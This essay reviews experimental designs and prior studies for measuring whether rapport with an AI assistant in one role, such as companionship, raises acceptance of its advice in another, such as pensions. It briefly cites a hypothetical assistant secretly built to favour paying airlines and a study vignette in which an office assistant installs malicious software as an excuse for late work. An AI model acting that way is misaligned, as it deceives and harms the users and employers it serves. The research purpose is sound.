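# Experimental designs for measuring cross-role trust transfer from AI assistants

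## What an experiment on cross-role trust transfer has to show

AI assistants offer many kinds of help through one chat window. Suppose Ruth, who is 52, spends her evenings for six weeks talking to one about a break-up. Its replies refer to things she told it the week before, and she comes to feel that it understands her. Then she asks it whether she should move an old workplace pension into a different fund. The assistant recommends the move, and Ruth makes it the next morning without asking anyone else.

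Cross-role trust transfer is one possible explanation of what Ruth did. The term means greater acceptance of an assistant's advice in one role because of rapport built with it in another. A role is the kind of help the assistant is giving at the time, such as companionship, tutoring or financial advice, together with the expectations that go with it. Rapport is the user's sense of being close to the assistant, liking it and being understood by it, which is distinct from believing it is accurate. Acceptance means changing a decision, or acting, in the direction the assistant advised, so Ruth's case counts only if she was not going to move the pension anyway. Checking is anything she might have done to test the advice first, such as reading the fund's fee schedule, phoning a pensions helpline or doing the sums herself.

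The causal claim implies that Ruth would have been less likely to move the pension if she had spent those six weeks using the same assistant for something that built no rapport. Nobody can observe both outcomes for Ruth, but an experimenter can compare groups of people. In the first stage, some of them use the assistant in a role that builds rapport. In the second, everyone gets advice from it in a different role.

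There is some reason to expect trust to transfer between roles. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, warn that long conversations and stored memories may lead users to feel they are dealing with a trusted friend, even though the assistant's abilities and aims remain uncertain. But they also point out that philosophers treat trust as directed at particular tasks, and people do seem to trust an assistant more with some tasks than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants used one general-purpose AI agent for five tasks. Mean trust ratings were between 3.85 and 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks, but 3.10 for drafting an email, where participants also most wanted to approve the agent's work. Trust in this small group therefore varied by task, but that doesn't rule out transfer. Ruth could trust her assistant less about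 pensions than about break-ups and still trust it more about pensions than she would have without the break-up talks.

### Trusting a source, liking it, and doing what it advises

The usual division of trust comes from research on colleagues. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) separates cognition-based trust, which rests on beliefs about a person's reliability and dependability, from affect-based trust, which rests on emotional bonds and mutual care. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) applies this division to AI and adds a second, between competence trust, which is trust that the assistant has the skills the job needs, and alignment trust, which is trust that it has the right motives towards the user. Six weeks of sympathetic conversation could easily make Ruth feel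 that the assistant is on her side while telling her almost nothing about whether it knows the rules on pension transfers. For her trust to transfer, that feeling has to substitute somehow for knowledge of the assistant's competence.

McAllister argued that as affect-based trust matures, it can start to shape beliefs about competence, and people explain away lapses that would once have worried them. He predicted that only cognition-based trust would lead managers to monitor a colleague less for control, and he linked affect-based trust to closer attention to the colleague's needs. If trust in assistants works the same way, Ruth's fondness for the assistant would reduce her checking only by raising her opinion of its competence.

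A little evidence from robots bears on that step. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel had 30 students solve visual puzzles beside a lamp-like robot that chose the right answers, mostly wrong answers, or no answers. Seven of the ten students beside the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, against one of ten beside the inaccurate robot. Accuracy had no detectable effect on affective trust, which stayed low in all three groups. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that attentive behaviour by a robot raised both kinds of trust. Together, these results suggest that warmth can make a robot seem more competent even where competence does not make it seem warmer. Manor and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are preliminary, with only ten students per group. They also measured trust through ratings and interview answers, so the students risked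 nothing by saying they trusted the robot.

The division is also less well supported than its popularity suggests. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, cite a meta-analysis of work teams in which scores for the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.76. They argue that affect-based trust, as researchers usually define it, consists largely of beliefs about the relationship and includes little about emotion or mood. An experimenter therefore cannot isolate feeling by giving people both questionnaires and statistically subtracting one score from the other. It is safer to vary rapport by design while keeping the assistant's displayed competence the same.

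Both kinds of trust are attitudes, whereas reliance is behaviour. According to *In AI We Trust?* (2019), the most widely used definition of trust in studies of people and machines is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, concludes that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, which is roughly Ruth's situation. But *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, lists workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task as other influences on reliance, and notes that people may say they trust a system but act as though they don't. Conversely, students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found human instructors more credible than AI but relied more on AI, for social reasons. A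 questionnaire showing that Ruth trusts her assistant more than she did in week one would therefore leave open whether she would move her pension on its advice, so the main outcome has to be something people do.

### Four rival explanations

If people who confide in an assistant accept more of its financial advice, at least four explanations other than trust transfer would fit that result.

One alternative explanation for apparent trust transfer is that people who like AI choose to use it more. They are more likely both to confide in an assistant and to follow its advice on pensions, and the confiding may have no effect on whether they follow the advice. Random assignment deals with this because the experimenter decides who has the rapport-building conversations.

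Another rival explanation is general reliance, a person's readiness to follow advice from any AI assistant because of disposition, habit or recent exposure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) traces some excessive reliance to a belief that the system is superior, which arises from complacency or from automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated output. Random assignment does not rule out this explanation, because six weeks of confiding could itself strengthen the habit of turning to AI. Ruth would then have followed a different company's assistant just as readily.

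Familiarity with the interface could also explain this. After six weeks of asking about recipes, Ruth knows how to phrase a question and how long the answers tend to be, and she may simply find advice in a familiar format easier to act on.

The remaining rival explanation is competence carry-over, in which a person uses an assistant's observed accuracy in one task to judge its likely accuracy in another. Perhaps the assistant correctly explained how to end a joint tenancy, and Ruth concluded that it would be right about pensions too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) observes that multipurpose systems encourage this kind of reliance across domains, while most research has stayed within a single task or domain. Competence carry-over is the hardest of the four to exclude because it is specific to one assistant, as rapport is, so using a different assistant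 in the second stage will not separate carry-over from rapport.

### The quantity to estimate

A four-group design addresses most of these rival explanations. The experimenter randomly assigns people to a first stage that either builds rapport or provides neutral contact of the same length, such as help with formatting documents. For the same-assistant comparison, the experimenter then randomly assigns people within each group to get second-stage advice from the assistant they already know or from a different one.

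Let Y(r, a) be average acceptance in the second role, where r is the first-stage contact (rapport or neutral) and a is the assistant giving the advice (same or other). Assistant-specific transfer is then

[Y(rapport, same) − Y(neutral, same)] − [Y(rapport, other) − Y(neutral, other)]

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Who gives the second-stage advice | Acceptance after rapport | Acceptance after neutral contact | Difference |
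|---|---|---|---|
| Same assistant | 52% | 44% | 8 points |
| Other assistant | 47% | 44% | 3 points |

Rapport raises acceptance of the familiar assistant's advice by 8 percentage points and of a stranger's advice by 3. Because people have no bond with the stranger, those 3 points reflect a general rise in readiness to follow AI advice. The remaining 5 of the 8 points are specific to the assistant with which people built the rapport.

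Familiarity cancels out because both groups in the top row have it. If knowing an assistant's interface adds 4 points to acceptance, the top row becomes 56% and 48%, but the difference is still 8 and the final answer still 5. The effect cancels out only if rapport and neutral contact give people equal practice with the assistant, and if familiarity adds the same amount in both groups. If people in the rapport condition chat for twice as long because they enjoy it, part of the 5 points may be practice.

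The subtraction does not remove competence carry-over. If the break-up conversations make the assistant look cleverer than the formatting help does, only the rapport group forms that impression, and only of that assistant, so the formula counts its effect as transfer. The experimenter has to prevent this by giving people in both first-stage conditions equal evidence of what the assistant can do.

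The single number can also mislead if people who have grown attached to one assistant resent being handed over to an unfamiliar one. Suppose acceptance is 44% in both same-assistant groups, 44% for the other assistant after neutral contact, and 39% for the other assistant after rapport. The formula gives 0 − (−5), again 5 points, although rapport has not made people more willing to follow the familiar assistant. Researchers should therefore report all four averages alongside the estimate. They also need a larger sample than a two-group study would, because the estimate carries the sampling error of four groups.

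Some researchers may care about all 8 points in the table, which measure how much more pension advice people accept from an assistant after confiding in it. Someone who loses money on a bad fund is harmed just as much if part of the effect is general. Given random assignment, the rapport stage also caused the 3 general points, and these would matter to a regulator worried that companion products make people more compliant with AI in general. The other 5 points measure the narrower effect of the bond with this particular assistant.

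### When carrying trust over is reasonable

None of this yet shows that Ruth made a mistake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines warranted trust as trust that results from the system's trustworthiness, and Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when it is well founded on the user's evidence about both competence and alignment. Some evidence from one role also applies in another. If the assistant told Ruth during those six weeks when it was unsure of something, and it was generally right to be unsure, she has learned something about how far to believe it when it sounds sure about pensions.

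Warmth is much weaker evidence. McAllister argued that people come to trust a colleague's motives when the colleague helps by choice, beyond what the job requires. A friend who spends six weeks of evenings listening gives up that time, which is evidence of the friend's motives, but an assistant gives up nothing, and its patience is part of a product that a company designed to appeal to users. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. A pension recommendation could be biased in the same way. Gabriel and colleagues add that too much trust in an assistant's competence is a particular problem where users lack expertise, for example in managing their finances.

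A test of unwarranted transfer therefore needs equal competence across its arms in the second stage as well as the first. Both assistants should give advice of the same quality, in the same words as far as possible, so that a difference in acceptance cannot reflect a difference in how good the advice was. The test also needs some advice that deserves rejection. Suppose half of the second-stage advice is sound and half is not, and take the same-assistant row of the table, again with invented figures. The neutral group accepts 60% of the sound advice and 28% of the unsound, which averages to 44%. The rapport group could reach its 52% by accepting 68% and 36%, or by accepting 76% and 28%. Overall acceptance rises by 8 points either way. In the first case, rapport has made people readier to accept any advice, including bad advice. In the second, it has led them to accept good advice they would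 otherwise have rejected, and it would be odd to call that a harm. An experiment with only sound advice could not distinguish these cases.

Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong or that the user had good reason to reject. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" only for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. They excluded several studies from their review because those studies recorded only measures such as agreement with the AI or switching to its answer. Participants have to be able to find the flaw in the unsound advice, such as a fee in the fund's documents that wipes out the promised gain. Otherwise, accepting the advice shows bad luck more than bad judgement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, so an experimenter should also record each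 participant's own choice before the assistant gives its recommendation.

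## Two earlier experiments that separate liking a source from its competence

The comparison between a familiar assistant and an unfamiliar one predates chatbots. In Reeves and Nass (1996), people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. Both computers asked about the same performance, so the difference had to come from which one was asking. People are polite to someone who asks about his own work, and these users seemed to treat the computer the same way. But being polite in a questionnaire takes little effort. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) applied the same comparison to people's behavior.

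### Doing a favour for a computer

Fogg and Nass randomly assigned 76 people to four equal groups. Everyone began with a task in which a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. The next task seemed unrelated. People compared as many or as few colours as they liked, supposedly to help the computer build a palette that matched human perception. Half did this on the computer that had run their search, and half moved to an identical one.

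After a useful search, people made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for the other computer. They also worked longer for the one that had helped them (104 seconds against 60) and got more comparisons right. After a mediocre search, the pattern reversed, at least for quality. People who stayed at the same computer made more mistakes than people who switched, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

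Good mood alone doesn't explain the useful-search result, because people who switched computers had an equally good search but did about half as much work as those who stayed. Switching might itself make people lose interest, but then it should have the same effect after a mediocre search. Fogg and Nass report that the gap between machines depended on how good the search had been. This comparison uses the same subtraction as the transfer formula, with favours in place of accepted advice.

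Measuring a favour matters here because a useful search shows the computer's skill as well as its helpfulness. Skill at searching gives participants no reason to compare colours for the computer, so Fogg and Nass could largely ignore whether judgements of its competence carried over to the second task. An experimenter who measures acceptance of advice has to account for this carry-over, because participants may accept advice from a computer simply because they think it is competent.

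The identical machines suggest a partial remedy, which is to tell participants that both assistants run on the same underlying model under different names. Someone reasoning only from observed accuracy should then expect the same accuracy from both, so a preference for the familiar one would be harder to attribute to competence. However, the bond may spread to the second assistant too. Takeuchi and Katagiri (1998), in *Reciprocity in Human-Computer Interaction and its Cultural Dependency*, ran a similar same-or-different comparison with Japanese and American subjects. They found reciprocity in both, with considerable differences between them in some conditions. They then asked Japanese subjects to help the computer that had helped them, a new one from the same group of computers, or a new one from another group. Subjects' reciprocity extended to the new computer from the same group, but not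 to the one from another group. If users feel the same way about a company's assistants, a second assistant from that company is a poor substitute for an unfamiliar one, and the measured difference will understate the effect of rapport.

### How much weight the 1997 result can bear

Some statistics in Fogg and Nass's short paper look odd. The t statistic for the number of comparisons is 14.60. With 19 people in each group, that implies a gap of about 4.7 standard deviations between the groups, with a typical person within about one comparison of their group's average. People who can choose when to stop rarely behave so uniformly. The tests of whether the machine effect depended on the search are also reported with 2 and 74 degrees of freedom, but a two-by-two design with 76 people should give 1 and 72. These may be reporting errors, and the averages may be right, but the statistics are too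 doubtful to use for planning a sample size.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried and failed to reproduce the reciprocity effect. They used a version of the experiment in which the computer helps with a desert-survival exercise. Students ranked seven items salvaged from a plane crash, and the computer then gave them either relevant facts about the items or useless ones, such as the early history of the flashlight. It also gave students a score of 47 out of 50 in the helpful condition and 13 in the unhelpful one. Among the 54 students in the analysis, the computer's helpfulness was not significantly related to how many colour rankings they went on to do.

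This is weaker evidence against Fogg and Nass than it seems. Every student stayed with the same computer, so Gerritsen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between machines. The number of favours also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 11.5 around a mean of 10.9, even after the researchers excluded seven people who had done far more than the rest. With that much spread, a true difference of five favours would reach statistical significance in fewer than four out of ten such experiments.

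Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that the effect itself may have faded, since their students had grown up with computers in a way that students in 1997 had not. That is a guess, but it makes it harder to assume that the 1997 result still applies. Today's assistants hold conversations, which might make people more inclined to treat them socially, but they are also ordinary, which might make people less inclined to. The logic of the comparison holds in either case, but the size of the effect has to be measured again.

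### Agreement and accuracy, varied separately

Fogg and Nass's design lacks a way to make a source likeable without also making it look capable. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) separates the two by using political agreement to create affinity and a deliberately meaningless task to test competence.

Participants, recruited online in the United States, sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". The categories were random, so nobody could get better at the task and everyone scored about 50%. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would help get young people interested in politics. After each answer they saw how one of four other participants had responded. On shape trials they also saw whether that response was correct.

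The four "participants" were algorithms, shown as animal photographs. Two agreed with the real participant on 80% of political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, which is chance. A source's politics therefore did not predict its skill. Participants saw 20 shape answers from each source, marked right or wrong, so an accurate source got about 16 right and a random one about 10. On shapes, all four gave the same answer as the participant about half the time, so none seemed especially agreeable on that task.

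Participants then saw 120 new shapes. For each one, they gave an answer, chose one of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could change their own. Marks and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice, first with 97 people and then with 101. Each cell below gives the figure from the original run, followed by the figure from the repeat.

| Source | Share of consultations | Rated competence at shapes, out of 100 | Answers changed when the source disagreed |
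|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

Someone with no preference would have consulted each source 25% of the time. People favoured accurate sources, but they also favoured like-minded ones. In the original run they consulted the like-minded coin-tosser more than the accurate opponent. In the repeat this difference was not statistically reliable, though people who cared only about accuracy would have clearly preferred the accurate opponent. In both runs they rated the like-minded coin-tosser as better at shapes than the accurate opponent, even though they had watched both answer.

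Those ratings suggest that political affinity influenced people at least partly by making a source seem more competent. In a statistical model, Marks and colleagues found that perceived competence accounted for part of the effect of politics on whom people consulted and all of its effect on whether they changed their answers. This is close to McAllister's suggestion that a bond with a colleague can influence beliefs about the colleague's ability. It is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because the researchers measured perceived competence rather than assigning it, so something else that goes with a high rating could be responsible.

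The selection of participants also favours the result. To reach the choice stage, people had to answer at least 11 of 12 questions correctly about which sources were more similar to them, which removed 57 of 154 people in the original run and 85 of 186 in the repeat. There was no equivalent test of whether people had noticed which sources were accurate. The remaining participants were therefore good at tracking agreement but not necessarily at tracking skill, which would make agreement look more influential than it is. A test with AI assistants should keep everyone it randomises, including people who never came to like the assistant.

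### The cost in correct answers

Marks and colleagues refer to "errors in judgement" in their abstract. Two of the researchers, Sharot and Sunstein (2018), point out in a newspaper account, *Would You Go to a Republican Doctor?*, that the way to earn most was to consult whoever had been best at blaps. But the paper's main results do not include the share of final answers that were correct. That figure may not exist for the repeat run, because no shape had a category fixed in advance and participants received no feedback in the choice stage. Participants believed their bonus depended on performance, but everyone who finished received the same $5.

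The loss can be estimated roughly by assuming that the sources kept their accuracy of 80% and 50% in the choice stage, and that people always adopted the answer they saw. Five of the six possible pairings included an accurate source, so someone who always picked the more accurate source would have been right 75% of the time. Picking at random would have given 65%. The choices people made in the original run give about 67%, around eight percentage points below the best possible result. Politics accounts for at most that much, because part of the gap reflects the ordinary difficulty of telling a good source from a bad one after 20 answers.

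All of the loss comes from failing to consult or follow the accurate sources. Following the like-minded source that answered at random did no more harm than ignoring it, because participants' own answers were no better than chance. The design therefore has a serious gap for studying overreliance, where the harm comes from following advice worse than what people could have managed alone.

### Choosing an adviser and following one

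The last column of the table has a further limitation. People saw a source's answer only if they chose to consult it, and those who never consulted a source dropped out of the comparison, which left 70 people in the original run and 75 in the repeat. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, argue that because of this selection, the figures cannot show a causal effect of politics on advice-taking. Someone who consults a political opponent about a particular shape may be unusually unsure of it, or unusually open to opponents.

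Zhang and Rand removed the choice of adviser by assigning the adviser's party at random. They had 3,206 American partisans rate the accuracy of ten non-political headlines, then showed them a rating from another participant and let them revise. Whichever party the adviser belonged to, the advice equalled the average rating given by professional fact-checkers. Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans moved about as much whichever party it came from. So the effect on advice-taking held under random assignment, but only for Democrats.

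They also varied the reward for an accurate final answer between one cent and $10. The larger reward did not detectably shrink the bias, as it should have if Democrats had known the Republican advice was good and simply disliked taking it. Democrats seemed to believe, wrongly, that Republicans were worse at the task. When told that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, participants revised their beliefs substantially. This is more encouraging than the blap results, where a strong political bias remained even after participants saw marked answers. Participants may have found a one-line summary much easier to use than 20 scattered trials.

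The selection problem is another reason to randomly assign second-stage assistants in the four-group design, but free choice is still worth measuring separately. Ruth chose whom to ask about her pension, and if rapport mainly affects whom people ask, an experiment without choice would miss that effect.

### From like-minded strangers to a familiar assistant

Political agreement is an odd proxy for rapport, because the sources, shown as animal photographs, never listened to participants or remembered anything about them. Marks and colleagues suspected that shared tastes in music or hobbies might have the same effect as shared politics, but they did not test this, and being understood is even less like political agreement than shared tastes are. Agreement may also look like evidence of good judgement. Someone who is sure that a lower voting age would engage young people will think that a source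 who agrees is right about something. A sympathetic reply about a break-up is less likely to look like evidence of good judgement, so rapport could affect perceived competence less than agreement does. It could also affect it more, if feeling understood matters more to people than being agreed with.

Marks and colleagues also did not include a politically neutral source, so they could not separate a bonus for like-minded sources from a penalty for opposing ones. Bonomi (2024) could separate them in *Disagreement Spillovers*, because he showed people an argument about a trade agreement either alone or together with a stance on abortion from the same source. In these survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults, the trade argument lost 13 to 20 percentage points of its effect when people disagreed with the stance on abortion, but gained nothing detectable when they agreed with it. The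 penalty disappeared when the two statements came from different sources, which is the same-source comparison again, with persuasion as the outcome.

If the blap results work the same way, they mostly show people shunning opponents. That would weaken the analogy, because a kind assistant belongs on the friendly side, where Bonomi found no effect. The mediocre search in Fogg and Nass's design creates a similar problem, because retaliation against an unhelpful computer would widen the gap between groups even if nobody rewarded a helpful one. The neutral contact in the four-group design therefore must not involve a cold or irritating assistant. The unfamiliar assistant may not be neutral either, because research cited in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

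Participants in the blap experiments also believed they were dealing with people. They may have assumed that a sensible person is sensible about most things, and it is unclear whether users assume the same of software. Fogg and Nass's participants did use a machine, but only for one web search, while Marks and colleagues' participants had 40 brief exposures to each source. Six weeks of evening conversations would give Ruth far more time to form a bond with the assistant, and also to catch its mistakes.

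## How people carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from task to task

Competence carry-over is the rival explanation that researchers cannot rule out by swapping in a different assistant. The more strongly people carry beliefs about an assistant's accuracy from one task to another, the more it confounds a transfer experiment.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people how much they trusted a household robot to do particular jobs, such as picking up a lemon or following a person. The participants then watched the robot succeed twice or fail twice at one kind of job, and rated their trust again. Their ratings changed more for jobs of the same kind than for jobs of a different kind. After the demonstrations, their trust in the robot for the job they had watched differed from their trust in it for another job of the same kind by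 an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. For a different kind of job, the average difference was 1.78 points. The pattern was the same for a simulated self-driving car.

Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed for the different kind of job, though less. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Someone whose rating wavers between 4 and 5 for no reason counts as having changed by one point, so the average change would be above zero even if the demonstrations had no effect. The comparison between kinds of job is more reliable, because such wavering should affect both.

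### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied how people carry beliefs about an AI assistant's accuracy across unrelated tasks. They had 240 American adults judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures, all with help from one simulated assistant whose answers were scripted. The assistant was right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% on the picture questions. Each task had ten questions, for a total of 7,200 trials. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

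Before each task, people said how likely the AI was to get the next question right, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in their own ability. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer for them. Whichever they chose, the screen then showed the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one. Finally, they said again how likely the AI was to be right next time.

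People who ended their first or second task with a belief in the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher began the next task about 3 points higher (a coefficient of 0.296). A simpler model that pooled everyone's answers gave an estimate of 4.3 points (0.432).

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also predicted whether people let it answer, with odds about 20% higher when the belief was 10 points higher. At a given level of belief in the AI, people who were more confident in themselves handed over fewer questions.

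Within each task, people changed their minds slowly. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues also asked people beforehand what they would believe after one correct answer from the AI, and after one wrong one. For example, someone who starts at 50 and expects to move to 60 after a correct answer is reasoning as if they had already seen the AI get two questions right and two wrong, since one more right answer makes three out of five. On average, people moved about half as far after each later answer as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, given their stated expectations.

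Slow updating would help a mistaken impression persist in a new task, even as evidence against it accumulates. These participants learned the correct answer seconds after each question. Ruth may not find out for years whether the pension advice was good, so an impression she brought from another role could last much longer.

### Two beliefs from the same person

People's final belief about an AI's accuracy on one task can correlate with their starting belief on the next even if the first belief didn't cause the second. For example, one participant may be optimistic about software and rate any AI at about 75, while another is wary and rates any AI at about 55. Neither uses the first task to judge how the AI will do on the second, but the participant with the higher belief at the end of the first task still has the higher belief at the start of the second.

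People differ in dispositional trust, their general tendency to trust automation. Biswas and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire at the start of their study, and each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with starting beliefs about the AI's accuracy that were 8.43 points higher. When they checked whether stable traits explained the carry-over, they adjusted for people's knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking, but not for dispositional trust, the most obvious candidate.

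The main model gives each person a separate baseline but assumes that this baseline is unrelated to the belief carried over from the previous task. That assumption is false if trusting people report higher beliefs throughout. An appendix gives a stricter model that compares each person only with themselves.

| How the model treats differences between people | Rise in the next starting belief for each 10 points of earlier belief |
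|---|---|
| Ignores them | 4.3 points |
| Gives each person a baseline, assumed unrelated to the earlier belief | 3.0 points |
| Compares each person only with themselves | 0.4 points |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At face value, almost all the apparent carry-over comes from differences between people.

An analyst with only these data would be wrong to take the estimate at face value, because each person contributes just two starting beliefs and the method pushes the estimate down.

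Suppose a participant happens to begin her second task unusually hopeful. Because people update slowly, she will probably end it hopeful too. By the third task this hopefulness has faded, so her starting belief falls just after her earlier belief has risen. This lowers the estimate even if beliefs do carry over. The true figure could be well above 0.4 points, but the experiment cannot show how far above.

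### What the AI did and what people believed about it

The random task order provides better evidence, because trusting people should be equally common among those who had just seen the AI's worst performance and those who had just seen its best. When Biswas and colleagues used the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task to predict people's starting belief in the next one, the coefficient was 0.088. The AI's accuracy differed by 60 points between grammar and the picture questions, which implies a difference of about 5 points in how accurate people expected it to be on the next task.

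When the researchers put actual accuracy and reported belief into the same model, the coefficient for accuracy fell to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. They take this to mean that subjective impressions, rather than actual accuracy, shape what people expect next, although they add that accuracy may affect those impressions.

That addition is enough to explain the result. Seeing correct answers raises a person's belief in the AI, which they carry into the next task. Adjusting for that belief means comparing people who ended the first task believing the same thing. If accuracy works by changing beliefs, it will make no difference among these people, even though it caused the change in belief. Similarly, rain causes falls by making pavements slippery, but among equally slippery pavements, whether the water came from rain makes little difference.

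Random ordering made the groups comparable, but matching them on a later belief also brings back differences in how trusting people were to begin with. Someone who still rates the AI at 60 after watching it get seven out of ten questions wrong was probably more trusting at the start than someone who gives it the same rating after nine right answers.

Researchers running a transfer experiment could easily make the same mistake by adjusting for perceived competence measured after the first stage. Rapport may increase acceptance partly by making an assistant seem more competent, as political agreement apparently did in the blap experiments. Adjusting for perceived competence would remove that part of the effect, and the researchers might wrongly report that there was no transfer. Dispositional trust is safe to adjust for if people fill in the questionnaire before random assignment, because the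 first stage cannot have changed it. Adjusting for it should also make the estimate more precise.

The 5-point difference is also hard to interpret because each accuracy level was tied to one task. People coming from the grammar task had seen more mistakes, but they had also done a different kind of work. Mistakes in grammar may look especially bad because people expect software to be good at it. Biswas and colleagues defend the fixed levels by saying that each person had to experience several levels of accuracy in turn, but they could have done this while varying which task got which level from person to person.

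Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had already run an experiment that avoids this problem. Their participants saw a simulated AI's answers to trivia and mathematics questions, each with the AI's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. At one point the AI gave several confident wrong answers, all on trivia in one version of the experiment and all on mathematics in the other. Bets then fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind.

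This analysis compares each person's bets with their own earlier ones, so a stable disposition cannot explain the drop. Boredom is also unlikely to explain it, because people in a related experiment who saw no such errors bet more as they went on. The main weakness is that people could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a smaller bet shows less confidence in their own reading of the AI, which is not quite the same as less willingness to follow it. Still, the evidence from Dhuliawala and colleagues that errors in one subject affect how people treat an AI in another is firmer than the 0.296 figure.

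### Would a rational user start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since their benchmark assumes that a rational user would reset their beliefs about an AI's accuracy completely between tasks. That is right only if the AI's accuracy in one task is no evidence about its accuracy in another.

Suppose someone thinks there are two equally common kinds of AI: good ones, which are right 80% of the time on any task, and poor ones, which are right 40% of the time. Before seeing any answers, this person should expect 60% accuracy. If an AI then gets eight out of ten grammar questions right, it is very probably a good one by Bayes' rule, and the person should expect about 79% accuracy when they start using it for travel planning. If it gets only three right, they should expect about 40%. These numbers are invented and the assumption is crude, but the example shows how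 someone can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still apply nearly everything they learned about an AI's accuracy on one task to another.

Soh and colleagues built what they call a rational Bayes model, in which watching a robot do one job changes a person's trust in it for other jobs, and the change is larger when the jobs are more similar. Their models predicted people's trust ratings for unfamiliar jobs better than earlier models that treated trust in a robot as a single quantity.

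A carry-over of 3 points in 10 could be too much, too little or about right, depending on how well an assistant's accuracy in one task predicts its accuracy in another. An experiment with scripted accuracy cannot measure that relationship.

### One AI's failures and the reputation of the rest

People also carry impressions from one AI system to others. The result mentioned earlier, that one algorithm's failures put people off unrelated ones, comes from Biswas and colleagues' summary of *One Bad Apple*, a survey experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024). *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies of government services that people generalise more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's.

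Moral judgements can spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. People who read the first version thought worse of that assistant and of others like it. On a seven-point scale of how likely chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally, the average was 3.93 after the sabotage story and 2.74 after the ordinary one. The effect was similar for human assistants.

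In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and people judged AIs in general or humans in general. The sabotage story still damaged the reputation of AIs (3.61 against 2.51) but had no detectable effect on the reputation of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. They measured moral judgements about a story, so their experiments do not show whether people would take less advice from a different AI.

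All of this work on spillover concerns failures or wrongdoing. A good experience with one assistant may not spread as far, just as Bonomi found a penalty for disagreement but no matching gain from agreement. Still, a first stage that changes how people see one assistant may change how they see all of them. The four-group design can detect this by comparing the assistant with an unfamiliar one.

That comparison will not correct for one group seeing more mistakes than the other in the first stage. Formatting help can contain visible errors, whereas a sympathetic reply about a break-up rarely has a right answer to check it against. Suppose rapport has no effect, and acceptance is 44% for both assistants after the break-up talks. In the neutral group, formatting errors reduce acceptance to 40% for the familiar assistant and, through spillover, to 42% for the other one. The transfer formula gives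 (44 − 40) − (44 − 42), or 2 points of transfer, even though rapport made nobody more willing to take advice.

The figures from Biswas and colleagues give a rough idea of how large such an error could be. If one group finished the first stage believing the assistant was 30 points more accurate than the other group did, a carry-over of 0.296 would leave its belief about 9 points higher at the start of the second. If half of people would otherwise let the AI answer, the link between belief and delegation would raise that share to about 54%. This estimate treats both correlations as causal, which is a generous assumption given the problems with the first. But the 4-point increase is nearly as large as the 5-point transfer effect in the earlier invented table.

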